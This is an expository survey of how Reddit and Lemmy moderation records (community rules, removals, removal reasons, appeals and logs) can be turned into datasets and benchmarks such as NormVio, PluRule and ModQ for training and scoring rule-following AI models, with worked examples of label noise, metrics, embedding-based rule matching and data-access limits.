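# Training rule-following models on community rules and moderators' decisions

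## How community moderation produces rules, decisions and reasons

Content moderation means deciding what people may post on an online service and taking down the rest. Facebook and TikTok each write one set of standards, which their software and contractors apply to everyone. Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, leaves much of the work to its users. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, a filing under a Californian transparency law, describes how Reddit's own safety teams enforce a sitewide content policy while volunteer moderators write and enforce further rules for each subreddit. Those volunteers take most of the moderation actions inside communities without Reddit's involvement, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*.

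The term "community rules" covers only the second layer, the rules a community writes for itself. These rules vary widely. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) shows that the only visible rule on r/sports in 2010 was a request not to downvote opinions one disagreed with, while r/politics had a long, categorised list by 2024.

Moderators have applied such rules to millions of comments, and many of their decisions survive in some form. These decisions interest people who build AI models, because a model that works as a moderator, or as an assistant under a company's instructions, must also apply rules that others wrote. Examples of written rules applied to real cases are expensive to commission, but communities produce them every day as a by-product of moderation.

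### One comment, from posting to restoration

Suppose Rule 4 of a houseplant subreddit is "No self-promotion". A member answers a question about a yellowing fern by saying that hers did the same last winter, that she wrote up what fixed it, and that the link is on her profile. The comment and the community are invented, but each step below happens to real comments.

The comment becomes public at once, along with some data about it. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes a large archive of Reddit and lists the main fields stored for each comment: the text, the author's account name, the time, the subreddit, the score, and identifiers for the parent comment and the post that began the thread. A researcher can use those identifiers to rebuild the conversation. None of the listed fields contains the community's rules as they were when the comment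 was posted. If the moderators reword Rule 4 next year, anyone who then matches the old comment to the current rules page will have the wrong text for that rule.

AutoModerator, Reddit's bot, checks the comment next. It flags or removes content by keywords and patterns that each community's moderators set. (Since August 2026 moderators can also use Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether content matches the intent of a rule, according to Android Authority.) The houseplant moderators have set AutoModerator to hold any comment that contains a web address. This one contains none, so it passes without leaving a record. If the bot had caught it, other members would never have seen it. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025), moderators said that filtered content appears only in the moderation queue, the page where Reddit collects items for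 them to review.

Bots make a large share of moderation decisions. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, obtained the moderation records of 126 subreddits. On an average day, bots removed 4,508 comments or marked them as spam, while humans did the same to 1,477. About three in four of those removals were therefore automatic, with no person checking the comment against a rule.

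Two hours later another member reports the fern comment as self-promotion. Only moderators can see the report, which appears in the queue and beside the comment, according to *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024). Reports matter because nobody in a large community can read everything. Without this report, the comment would probably have stayed up, and a researcher might later have counted it as compliant although no moderator had looked at it. Statisticians call labels selective when they exist only for the cases that someone chose to examine.

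A volunteer moderator now opens the queue, reads the comment, visits the author's profile, finds that half of her recent comments link to the same blog, and removes this one. The removal is an enforcement decision: a moderator's or bot's choice to remove or approve a post or comment. The moderation log records the time, actor, action and target. Li and colleagues explain that moderators cannot edit the log and that only the moderators of that subreddit can read it, though some communities publish theirs. Everyone else sees "[removed]" in place of the text. On a post, "[deleted]" means that the author took it down. The text may survive elsewhere. The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* (2021) reported that removed posts remained visible in users' comment histories. But a researcher who collects the thread a month later will find mostly what moderators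 and authors left up, so conclusions drawn from it will suffer from survivorship bias.

The log does not record the moderator's visit to the profile, although that visit settled the matter. Most of the 110 moderators in the survey by Bajpai and Chandrasekharan regularly leave the queue to check the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier moderation of the same item. A model given only the fern comment and the moderator's decision lacks the evidence for that decision.

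The moderator may also explain the removal by giving a removal reason, such as a public reply citing Rule 4. This explanation ties the decision to a rule. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, relied on such replies and kept only those that gave a rule's number or its exact words. Often there is no usable reason. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied the published logs of 24 subreddits and found interpretable reasons for 594,000 of 3.7 million comments, about 16%. Some of those reasons, such as "removed with 10+ reports", explain what drew attention to the comment but not which rule it broke. The person who wrote the comment may not be given a reason either. Reddit has tested automatic notices for people whose posts moderators removed without a reason, but it left comments out of the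 test, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*.

Our fern owner does notice, and writes to the moderators through modmail, the private message system that a subreddit's moderators share. She argues that she sells nothing and that her page answers the question in the thread. Her message is an appeal, a user's request that moderators reconsider a removal or a ban. Bans have a more formal procedure. Reddit automatically treats a banned user's first reply to the ban notice as an appeal, as *AppealMod* (2023) describes. The moderators may grant it, deny it, ask questions first, ignore it, or mute the user for up to 28 days.

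A second moderator agrees and approves the comment, which restores the text and adds a second entry to the log. This is a reversal, meaning a later decision that undoes an earlier one, whether or not an appeal prompted it. The comment is now also a disputed case, because two moderators took conflicting actions on it. Outsiders can see none of this, and Li and colleagues class approvals as invisible work because only someone who remembered seeing "[removed]" could tell that anything had happened. Moderators can find the argument that persuaded the second moderator in modmail, but the log shows only that he disagreed with the first.

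The final decision in a case is not always the more careful one. In one example from Alipour and colleagues, AutoModerator removed a comment because of a filtered word, a moderator restored it, and another moderator removed it again. Alipour and colleagues treat the last action as the correct label because it persisted. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the last moderator read the rule correctly.

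### Why the record looks like ready-made supervision

In machine learning, supervision means examples that come with the right answer attached. The fern comment seems to supply it several times over. Rule 4 is a specification, a written statement of how a model or a person should behave. The removal is a judgement that the comment falls under that rule, the removal reason cites the clause, and the reversal corrects the judgement. It is hard to think of another public source that offers all of this about ordinary writing at this scale.

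The usual alternative is for a research team to write instructions, collect a sample of texts, and pay annotators to sort them into categories such as "offensive" and "not offensive". Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that a classifier trained this way generally learns the boundary used in one annotation scheme, and that a change of policy can mean labelling new data and adapting the model.

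Moderators, by contrast, apply thousands of different rules. The benchmark that Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, in *PluRule*, built from Reddit covers 2,885 rules in 1,989 communities. This variety is the best reason to expect the material to work. If one community welcomes a joke that another removes, a model with a single fixed idea of bad behaviour must get one of the two cases wrong. To get both right it needs some information about the community, and the rule text is the obvious place to find it. (It is not the only place. A model that sees the subreddit's name could learn each community's habits and skip the rules.)

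Moderators also know their communities, and members tell them when they get a case wrong. Hired annotators usually have neither advantage. Moderators are unpaid, and Alipour and colleagues cite an estimate that volunteer moderation on Reddit is worth at least $3.4 million a year.

Labels bought from annotators still have advantages. Annotators judge every item in the sample, including those no user would report. Several can judge the same item independently, so the team can measure how often they disagree. The team can also show them exactly what the model will see. By contrast, a moderator typically decides alone, on an item that someone else has flagged, using context that nobody stores.

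### Three ways to use rules and decisions

The most direct use is training on labelled cases. A developer collects comments labelled as breaking a rule (violating comments) and comments labelled as breaking none (compliant comments), then adjusts a model until its answers match the labels, which may be wrong in either direction. Whether the model can learn anything about rules depends on what it receives with each comment. Park and colleagues appended the text of one rule to each comment and asked for a yes or no. The "yes" examples were removed comments with the rule they had broken. The "no" examples were of two kinds, comments that moderators had left alone, with the same rule, and removed comments with a wrong rule from the same subreddit, such as a referral code next to "No Politics". To get the second kind right, a model has to compare the comment with the rule, because spotting a bad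 comment isn't enough. The model in *Asking For It* (2025) receives all of a community's rules at once and picks the one that best applies. Both are rule-conditioned models, which receive the text of the rules with each case and use it to decide.

The second use trains a model on graded attempts. The grader can be a reward model, which developers fit to moderators' past decisions so that it gives high scores to text the moderators would have accepted. It can also be a judge, a language model that scores each attempt against the rules in its prompt. The model in training writes replies for the houseplant forum, for example, the grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. A reply that advertises a shop should score badly under Rule 4. The procedure reinforces whatever scores highly, even when the score is undeserved, so a grader that has learned the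 moderators' mistakes passes them on to the model.

The third use involves no training. The developer puts the rules into the prompt, so a community that changes a rule can update the prompt within hours. The prompt may also include a few precedents, which are earlier decided cases that guide a new decision. Mazzoni and Failla convert each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then choose the five past cases whose numbers are closest to those of the new message. For Reddit, all five must come from the same subreddit. If adding precedents improves the answers, that does not prove the model has understood the earlier decisions. Mazzoni and Failla cite research in which examples in a prompt helped even when some of their labels were wrong, because examples also show the format of an answer and the range of possible answers.

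### Scoring a model against the record

All these methods inherit label noise, which means wrong labels in the data. If moderators removed 100 comments under Rule 4, and a careful reader would find that 8 of them promoted nothing, those 8 labels are noise. Noise can arise without bad judgement. Almost 40% of the comments that Alipour and colleagues examined were in the log because moderators had put the entire thread under review, and a comment removed with its thread may not have broken any rule itself. Scattered errors mostly make what a model learns less precise, but consistent errors are worse. If moderators habitually remove criticism of themselves as "uncivil", the model learns that criticism is uncivil, and a test drawn from the same log will count that mistake as correct.

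Accuracy, the share of right answers, can mislead when violations are rare. If 10 of 100 comments break a rule, a model that approves everything is 90% accurate but catches no violations. Its macro-F1 is much lower. For each class, precision P is the share of the model's answers for that class that are right, and recall R is the share of the class that the model finds. The F1 score combines them as 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over the classes. The model that approves everything scores 0.95 on compliant comments and 0 on violating ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. A second model that catches 6 of the 10 violations and wrongly flags 4 compliant comments is only slightly more accurate, at 92%, but its macro-F1 is 0.78.

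Exact-rule accuracy, which Mazzoni and Failla call exact-match accuracy, is the share of cases in which a model names the labelled rule or correctly answers that no rule was broken. Suppose the labels on four comments are Rule 2, Rule 4, none and none, and the model answers Rule 2, Rule 1, none and Rule 3. The model correctly judges whether a rule was broken in three of the four cases, but its answer matches the label in only two, so its exact-rule accuracy is 50%. A model that always answers "none" would also score 50% on a test that pairs every violating comment with a compliant one, so Mazzoni and Failla report separate results for violating and compliant comments as well.

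A model can do well on all these scores by applying the text of Rule 4 to the comment, or by learning what houseplant moderators tend to remove and ignoring the rule. Changing the rule shows which it is doing. If Rule 4 now allows links to free guides, a model that follows the rule should leave the fern comment up, while a model that imitates the moderators will still remove it. Anyone who wants a model to obey new instructions needs one that follows the rule. The question is under what conditions pairs of community rules and enforcement decisions teach a model to follow the rules it is given.

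## Collecting decisions and matching each to a rule

An example that tests whether a model follows a rule needs the comment's text, the moderators' decision, the rule behind that decision, and the rule's wording at the time. Reddit keeps these in different places and hides a comment's text as soon as a moderator removes the comment. Researchers have found several workarounds, but each loses a different part of the example.

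### What each source records

The simplest method is to copy comments as people post them and check later which ones were removed. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) describes a dataset collected this way. From May 2016 to March 2017, a program saved comments from r/all, a feed that draws on most public subreddits. It used Reddit's API (application programming interface), which lets outside software request data from the site. Twenty-four hours later, the program looked up each comment again by its identifier. If Reddit returned "[removed]", the program took the original text from its saved copy. This produced 4,605,947 removed comments.

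Many of the collected comments were poor examples. Moderators told Chandrasekharan and Gilbert that removing a comment sometimes removes its replies too, so the researchers discarded 1,051,623 replies to removed comments. They also discarded 101,502 warnings written by AutoModerator and everything from non-English subreddits. They then dropped every subreddit with fewer than 5,000 removals, which left 2,831,664 comments from 100 subreddits.

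None of those comments comes with a rule. The label "[removed]" rules out deletion by the comment's author, but *Bottom-up Systems at Scale* (Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) points out that either a volunteer moderator or Reddit's own staff could have taken the comment down, so the decision may not concern a community rule. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert sorted more than 40,000 of the comments under eight broad norms, such as a norm against personal attacks, by grouping comments that used similar words and then naming the groups. The names therefore describe the removed text and are not rules that any community wrote.

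In *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) used the same method on 56 subreddits in English, German, Spanish and French, but waited a week before checking. They collected 1.8 million comments in three weeks, and moderators removed 1.84% of them. When the researchers rechecked a separate set of 452,000 comments more than two months after posting, they found that the seven-day check had caught 92.89% of the removals. A 24-hour check probably catches fewer, since removals in their data were most frequent over the first three days.

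The missing 7% hardly affects the comments labelled as kept, because at a removal rate of 1.84%, only about one in 700 of them would be a late removal. It matters more for the removed comments, because late removals may differ from quick ones. A comment removed after ten days may have been in a quiet thread, or the moderators may have argued about it.

Ye and colleagues also saved each subreddit's rules every week or two, so they knew the wording in force. They still did not know which rule a moderator had applied. They asked three annotators to pick the rule for each of 145 removed comments from a subreddit about stocks, but these picks are outsiders' guesses at the moderators' reasons.

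A moderation log holds more information than a single later check because it shows approvals as well as removals. If one moderator removes the fern comment on Monday and another restores it on Tuesday, a program that checks only on Sunday finds an ordinary comment and labels it compliant. Some subreddits publish their logs through publicmodlogs, a bot account that moderators add to their team to read the log and make it public. Logs record reasons less consistently than decisions, as Alipour and colleagues found, and only communities that accept outside scrutiny publish their logs.

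A moderator's public reply that cites a rule also matches the removed comment to that rule, which streaming does not do. The reply stays up but the comment does not, so the researcher needs another copy of the comment. Until 2023 that copy usually came from the Pushshift archive.

Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, comes closest to a complete record. It runs on thousands of independent servers, each with its own volunteer-moderated communities. Anyone can read the servers' moderation logs through a free API. Communities write their rules in a public self-description, and *Asking For It* reports that researchers can use the log to recover the description as it stood at each removal.

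Two sources outside these discussion sites are useful for comparison. On Wikipedia, editors debate for about a week whether to delete an article, citing policies by name, and then an experienced editor closes the debate with a decision. The debates contain much fuller reasoning than any Reddit record, and Wikipedia keeps every old version of its policies, but only administrators can read an article after it is deleted. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain their removals and to send these "statements of reasons" to a public database. Each statement includes the kind of restriction, the law or contract term behind it, and whether software made the decision. Because the statements leave out the post, they can be used to count a platform's decisions but not to train a model to make them.

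| Source | Text of the item | Link to a rule | Wording of the rule at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streamed comments | Yes, saved before removal | None | Only if the researcher saves the rules too |
| Published subreddit logs | Usually | Sometimes, in a short reason | No |
| Moderators' public replies | Only if an archive has a copy | Yes, if the reply cites one | No |
| Lemmy logs | Often | Often, in the moderator's reason | Yes |
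| Wikipedia deletion debates | Not after deletion | Yes, in the arguments | Yes, in the policy's page history |
| EU statements of reasons | No | A law or a term of the platform's contract | No |

### Working back from a moderator's reply

Park and colleagues built their corpus, NormVio, from moderators' replies. They took the 100,000 subreddits with the most subscribers in April 2021, fetched the latest 500 comments by each moderator, and kept those that replied to a removed comment. They searched these for replies that cite a rule, such as "This comment violates Rule 2", and excluded ones that don't, such as "please calm down".

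The search's main advantage is that it requires no interpretation, but it depends on the rules keeping their numbers. If the moderators later insert a new rule at the top of the list, the old Rule 2 becomes Rule 3, and every earlier reply that cites "Rule 2" points to the wrong text.

Park and colleagues then looked for the removed comments in Pushshift. They recovered 20,137 but could not find another 20,727, so about half of the violations they had identified lack the comment's text. They still released the conversations for those violations, for research on predicting a violation from the discussion before it. The corpus covers 3,234 subreddits and 24,916 rules. Each violating comment comes with its conversation, its subreddit and the specific rule it broke. It also has a broad type, such as harassment or spam, which a trained classifier assigned from the rule's text.

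### Matching replies to rules by meaning

Many moderators paraphrase a rule without giving its number or exact words, and NormVio leaves out those comments. For PluRule, Kachwala and colleagues instead matched comments to rules by meaning. They started from a copy of the Pushshift archive with about 15 billion comments and took those that moderators had marked as official. They excluded comments from accounts with bot-like names and replies made directly to a post, because they wanted violations in comments. This left about 10 million moderator comments. In November 2025 they asked Reddit's API for each subreddit's current rules, then dropped adult communities and those with fewer than two rules, leaving about 9 million moderator comments and 131,400 rules in 17,468 subreddits.

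A language model then turned every comment and every rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The usual way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. Texts with the same meaning should score close to 1. Kachwala and colleagues matched a moderator's comment to a rule if the two scored above 0.79. If more than one rule scored above 0.75, they discarded the comment as ambiguous. This left 672,493 matches.

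The researchers kept a match only if they had the violating comment, everything above it in the thread, and a compliant comment from the same post. They rejected any thread in which an author or moderator had removed something, and any violating comment that its author had edited into compliance. This left 16,289 cases. Most of the others were rejected because some text was missing, so the remaining cases lean towards milder violations.

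A moderator may mention a rule without enforcing it, for example when answering a question about its meaning. So Kachwala and colleagues gave each remaining moderator comment to another language model, which classified it as stating a violation, merely discussing the rule, or unrelated to the rule. The model confirmed 13,371 violations, roughly one for every 670 of the 9 million moderator comments.

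To check the labels, three of the researchers read 100 moderator comments from English-language subreddits and matched each to a rule themselves. The pipeline agreed with their final answer in 96 cases. All four errors were among the 12 cases in which one reader had disagreed with the other two. With only 100 comments, the true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 90% and 98%. The readers judged which rule the moderator meant, not whether it had been broken, so the labels could be 96% accurate even if the moderators had made many bad decisions.

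### An ambiguous match, worked by hand

Kachwala and colleagues print one PluRule case in full, from r/santamonica in December 2020. In an argument about a hotel development, one member accused another of working for a businessman, whom he or she then called a crude name. PluRule labels this comment as breaking Rule 6, "No calling people paid shills just because they disagree with you", though Rule 2, "Respect other redditors", is an obvious alternative.

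Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns respect and one for how much it concerns paid advocacy. The real embeddings have 4,096 numbers, and none has such a clear meaning. Let Rule 2 be (1, 0) and Rule 6 be (3, 4). Rule 6's first number is above zero because calling someone a shill is also disrespectful. The lengths of these vectors are 1 and 5.

If a moderator pastes the text of Rule 6 into the reply, the reply's embedding is (3, 4). Its similarity to Rule 6 is (3×3 + 4×4) / (5×5) = 1.00, and its similarity to Rule 2 is 3/5 = 0.60. Only the similarity to Rule 6 meets the thresholds, so the pipeline records a violation of Rule 6.

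Suppose the moderator instead writes, "Please be respectful, and stop calling people shills." This reply is at (4, 3). Its similarity to Rule 6 is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96, and its similarity to Rule 2 is 4/5 = 0.80. Both exceed 0.75, so the pipeline discards the case, even though the comment and the decision haven't changed. A reply of only "Rule 6" would probably fail too, because it has so little meaning to compare, though Park and colleagues' search would have accepted it.

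Discarding the ambiguous reply is reasonable, since the benchmark allows only one right answer and this moderator named two faults. But Kachwala and colleagues discarded 174,412 comments as ambiguous, about one for every four they kept. In these comments two rules overlap, and a model that has to apply a whole list of rules will often encounter such overlaps.

Even a clean match can be disputed. Rule 2 protects members of the subreddit, so it hardly covers the crude name in the r/santamonica comment, which is aimed at the businessman. The remark about working for him is aimed at a member. It fits Rule 6 closely, but a reasonable moderator could also call it disrespectful, and a model that answers "Rule 2" for that reason gets no credit.

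### Decisions up to 2023, rules from 2025

PluRule pairs the r/santamonica comment from December 2020 with rules from November 2025. Every case in the benchmark has this mismatch, and the gap is at least two years and eight months because the latest moderator replies come from just before March 2023.

Ye and colleagues took weekly snapshots of rules over seven and a half months and found that fewer than 0.93% were edited per week. If each rule had an independent 0.93% chance of an edit every week, roughly 73% would be edited at least once over 139 weeks (1 − 0.9907^139). The true share is surely lower, because 0.93% is an upper limit and some rules probably change repeatedly while others never do. Many of the edits only fixed capitals or punctuation, but some changed the meaning. For example, in one week r/antiwork replaced a rule against politicians and CEOs with one against politicians,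 employers, landlords and police.

PluRule's matching excludes some decisions made under outdated rules. If a community has deleted or completely rewritten a rule, an old reply that quotes it will not resemble any current rule, and the case is dropped. But the matching can miss a change in a rule's details if the heading stays the same. If the houseplant moderators kept the heading "No self-promotion" but began allowing links to free guides, an old reply that quoted the heading might still match. The fern comment would then enter the corpus as a violation of a rule that now permits it, and the benchmark would reward a model for imitating the old decision. Kachwala and colleagues acknowledge that some of their matches may be anachronistic, but they do not estimate how many.

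Old copies of the rules pages would help. The Internet Archive has some, but Baker and Kadiyala (2026), in *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit*, warn that even popular communities have gaps of months to more than a year between copies. Researchers could still keep only the cases in which the copies before and after the decision agree.

### Taking the rules from the log

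The Lemmy corpus avoids the problem because its rules date from the time of the decision. *Asking For It* built the corpus to train ModQ, a rule-conditioned model. The researchers gathered lists of Lemmy servers, followed links between servers to find more, and downloaded the moderation logs. Servers copy content from one another, so the researchers took from each server only the communities it hosts. They kept English comments whose text survived in the log and whose moderator had given a reason. They left out mass removals, and comments that moderators later restored, which makes the labels cleaner but removes many of the disputed cases.

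Lemmy communities have no standard format for rules. One may number them, while another puts them in a welcome paragraph. The ModQ team used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to extract a list of rules from each community's description. Three of the researchers checked 100 of these lists and measured an accuracy of 86.9%. Extraction is probably the weakest step in the process, because an error changes the text of the rules that the rule-following model will read.

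Linking the decision to a rule was easier. About 80% of the moderators' reasons gave a rule number, which a text search can find, and the number refers to the list in force on that day. For the other 20%, the team compared embeddings, as PluRule does, but with a stricter threshold of 0.85. They checked 50 of these matches and found no mistakes, which is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The finished corpus has 19,016 removed comments and 21,518 compliant ones from 413 communities, with an average of six rules to choose from.

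Lemmy's corpus is therefore better dated than PluRule, but it includes about a fifth as many communities, and those that contribute most are about news, politics, technology and memes. A researcher who wants unusual rules will find more on Reddit.

### Choosing comments that broke no rule

Moderators seldom mark a comment as acceptable, so anyone building a corpus has to treat some form of inaction as approval. The choice of which comments to count as approved affects how hard the task is and what a model can learn from it.

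In the Lemmy corpus, the compliant comments are a random sample from the communities that supplied the removed ones. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert also sampled at random within each subreddit. Random comments are easy to collect, but they tend to come from calmer threads than the removed comments, and on other subjects. A model could therefore do well without using the rules, by learning that a comment from a heated argument about an election is usually a violation.

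Park and colleagues made this shortcut harder to use. For each violating comment, they took up to two unmoderated conversations under the same post, choosing those closest to it in length. PluRule's pairs are more closely matched. The compliant comment comes from the same post as the violation, sits at the same depth in the thread or one level higher, and has no reply from a moderator. When several comments qualified, Kachwala and colleagues preferred the one that shared the most earlier comments with the violation, so the two may even reply to the same person.

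If several candidates were still tied, they took the one with the lowest score from users' votes, to include unpopular comments that followed the rules. This makes the benchmark harder but may also introduce errors. People downvote rule-breaking as well as unpopular opinions, so a comment with a very low score is more likely than most to be a violation that no moderator noticed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their own unmoderated comments may include such violations.

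The proportion of violations in a dataset also matters, because it affects how many of a model's flags are correct. Violations make up half of PluRule's comments and 39% of NormVio's, but under 2% of the stream that Ye and colleagues recorded. If a model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant comments, 89% of its flags are correct on a balanced test, compared with 13% at a violation rate of 1.84%. With so many false flags, moderators would soon stop reading them.

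### What researchers can obtain in late 2026

Most of the Reddit corpora would be hard to rebuild because Pushshift closed to the public in 2023 after a dispute with Reddit over its data terms. Baker and Kadiyala report that it later reopened only to moderators, who can search only the communities they moderate. Copies of the old archive still circulate, and Kachwala and colleagues used one. But according to Baker and Kadiyala, Reddit asks researchers not to share removed content publicly and not to train machine-learning models on its data without permission. Data-protection duties and copyright exceptions for research also vary by country, so a copy that is lawful for a university in one country may be unlawful for a company in another.

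Those who already have access to the API can still stream new comments. The limit is 1,000 requests every ten minutes, or 144,000 a day, which is enough for a corpus like the one Ye and colleagues built, which grew by about 86,000 comments a day. The greater difficulty is that public access is ending. Reddit's changelog of 8 October 2026, which Releasebot reproduces, set 31 October as the last day for new requests for public access. Reddit will start cutting off unregistered apps and users on 12 January 2027 and will end the remaining public access in March. Developers are supposed to move their apps and bots to Reddit's Developer Platform, but the notice does not mention researchers.

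Baker and Kadiyala published a free tool in July 2026 that follows chosen users or communities and rechecks their posts at fixed intervals. In a three-day trial with 1,807 users, its daily checks ran an average of 34 seconds off schedule. The tool uses the same API, so it will need another way to get data by the spring unless Reddit makes an exception. Even researchers with access may not get everything from the API. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, a Brazilian research group's assessment of the platform's openness, found that the same search returned different numbers of posts depending on how results were sorted.

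Reading the public website instead is becoming harder. Reddit scheduled support for RSS feeds, which let software follow new posts without the API, to end on 13 November 2026. *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Reddit administrator who blamed large-scale scraping, the automated copying of web pages. In late October Reddit also announced that it would move to a site mainly for logged-in users, starting with tests outside the United States. Nearly 59% of its daily visitors were logged out in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026). Readers of a published paper could then need an account to look up an example from it.

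Academics can apply to Reddit for Researchers, which Reddit runs with the non-profit OpenMined. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* reports dozens of participants. The section on researchers in Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* covers only non-commercial work by those participants and by academics at accredited universities. A company that wants to train a commercial model needs a licence, such as those Google and OpenAI signed in 2024. No licence will include appeals, because Reddit has promised never to license private messages or modmail, according to ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy*.

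Existing collections are an alternative for some questions. Fleet's *Exploring AusReddit* describes an Australian university databank with more than 131 million comments from 593 subreddits. Other researchers can search its aggregate data, which is useful for studying language but does not pair comments with moderators' decisions.

Moderators may soon have the best records. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Rules Hub, Reddit's new moderation tool, lets moderators choose which rules to enforce automatically and then review logs of how each rule performs. Such logs could link each decision to a rule from the start, so researchers would not need to match them. Researchers would have to persuade moderators to share the logs and Reddit to allow it. The decisions would also come from a language model, so a new model trained on them would mostly learn to copy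 the old one.

Privacy limits what researchers share, because people whose comments moderators removed may not want them in a permanent dataset. NormVio and PluRule therefore contain only comment identifiers and labels, and users must fetch the text from Pushshift. Park and colleagues did this so that people who had a comment deleted from Pushshift would also have it removed from NormVio. Ye and colleagues instead removed names and other personal details and share their data only with researchers who accept their terms.

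Releasing identifiers protects people but makes the corpus depend on the archive. When ModQ reused NormVio, Reddit's restrictions prevented it from fetching the communities' full rule lists or completing rules that NormVio had cut short. ModQ instead built each community's list from the rules that appeared in the data. The average comment came with three rules, whereas NormVio's communities had originally averaged 7.7. The shorter lists make choosing a rule easier, and they omit the rules that moderators had not cited in the collected replies.

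The ModQ team did not release their Lemmy data, although anyone can read the logs. *Asking For It* explains that a ready-made collection could hurt the targets of abusive comments again, draw mobs to the people who wrote them, and expose moderators to retaliation. These people are easier to find in a sorted file than in thousands of separate logs. Other researchers can repeat the collection through Lemmy's API, but their data will differ, so they cannot check ModQ's individual labels.

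## How far the written rules describe what moderators remove

NormVio, PluRule and the Lemmy corpus all pair a removed comment with a rule, and the rule often explains the removal. But moderators also remove comments that no rule covers and leave up comments that a rule plainly forbids, so anyone who builds a corpus has to decide how to interpret those cases. They can treat the written text as the standard and the moderators' decisions as noisy readings of it. They can also treat the moderators' practice as the standard and the text as only a rough summary, or use each to correct the other.

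Which labels count as errors depends on whether the standard is the written rules or the moderators' decisions. Suppose members of a houseplant subreddit post ten comments in a month that only say thanks. No rule forbids this, but the moderators think such comments clutter the threads and remove nine. In the same month, popular regulars post ten links to their own shops. Rule 4 forbids self-promotion, but the moderators leave eight of the links up.

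If the written rules are the standard, 17 of these 20 decisions are wrong: the nine removed thank-yous and the eight surviving links. If the standard is what the moderators usually do, only three are wrong: the thank-you they left up and the two links they removed. The builder could also use the rules and the decisions to correct each other, by asking the moderators what they want. They might say that they don't want thank-yous and will write a rule against them, but admit that they have been going easy on friends who post links. Nine decisions would then be wrong: the surviving thank-you and the eight surviving links. A model that applied the current rules literally would match 15% of the moderators' original decisions, and one that had learned their habits would match 85%.

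### The case for each standard

The best argument for the written rules is that people can read them before they post. A model working under a company's instructions is like a new member, who has the rules but not years of experience in the community. If its training rewards habits that contradict the rules, the model learns to disregard the rules.

Some evidence also suggests that the written rules cover most removals. In *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, Guo and Caine (2025) compared 96 removed posts and comments with Reddit's policy and the subreddits' rules. They judged that every removed item broke the policy or a rule, and that none of 96 items left up by moderators did. Such perfect agreement is a little suspicious, because the person judging apparently knew which items moderators had removed. One of the removed items also read only "White people problems", which another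 reader might have let pass.

The main objection to using the text of the rules is that there may be too little of it. Some rules also leave the decision to the moderators. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* gives the example "Bans are enforced at moderators discretion", and it is hard to see how any ban could violate that rule.

The best argument for relying on a community's practice over its written rules is that members learn what the community accepts largely by watching what happens there. Members interviewed for *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022) said that a small, like-minded subreddit can rely on shared norms instead of formal rules. Most interviewees in *WallStreetBets* (2021), a study of Reddit's best-known stock-trading forum, were not very familiar with the forum's rules, and one said that the moderators allowed nearly anything. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online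 Communities* (2026) describes r/autism and r/lgbt as having no formal limits on topic, although implicit norms narrow the discussion.

If moderators' practice is the standard for what should be removed, moderators as a group can never be wrong, even if they always remove criticism of themselves. There may also be no single practice to learn, since Alipour and colleagues found that about one moderation case in seven was disputed.

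It makes sense to use written rules and moderators' removals to correct each other, because removals can reveal norms that nobody wrote down and the rules can include norms that nobody has broken yet. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) notes that a classifier trained on removals cannot learn a ban on spoilers in a subreddit where nobody has posted any. It also describes moderators turning norms they already enforce into written rules. Precedents can supplement the rules too, although Mazzoni and Failla found that they helped more in PluRule's largest communities than across its test set.

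The difficulty is that someone must decide whether to follow the text or the moderators' practice in each conflict. The houseplant moderators could answer a question, but nobody can ask the moderators of 1,989 communities about decisions they made years ago. An outsider who guesses is partly writing a new standard. For a model that has to obey new instructions, a workable compromise is to follow the text wherever it is clear, use practice to interpret vague words and find missing rules, and add those rules to the text the model receives. How much work this takes depends on how much text and practice differ.

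### What communities write down

*Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 1,000 subreddits drawn at random from 10,000 popular ones. A researcher visited each subreddit and copied its rules by hand. Only 523 had any rules, with an average of about seven each. Using a classifier, the team estimated that about a quarter of 100,000 subreddits, many of them barely active, had rules.

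The researchers then sorted the 3,789 rules into 24 types. A rule could belong to several types. Three types were very broad, such as whether a rule tells people what to do or what not to do. The table lists some of the narrower ones.

| Type of rule | Share of all rules | Share of subreddits with rules that have one |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences and enforcement | 20.8% | 56% |
| Format | 14.0% | 45% |
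| Links and outside content | 9.7% | 37% |
| Off-topic content | 7.2% | 39% |
| Personality ("be civil") | 6.4% | 40% |
| Harassment | 4.1% | 24% |
| Spam | 3.9% | 24% |
| Hate speech | 3.2% | 20% |

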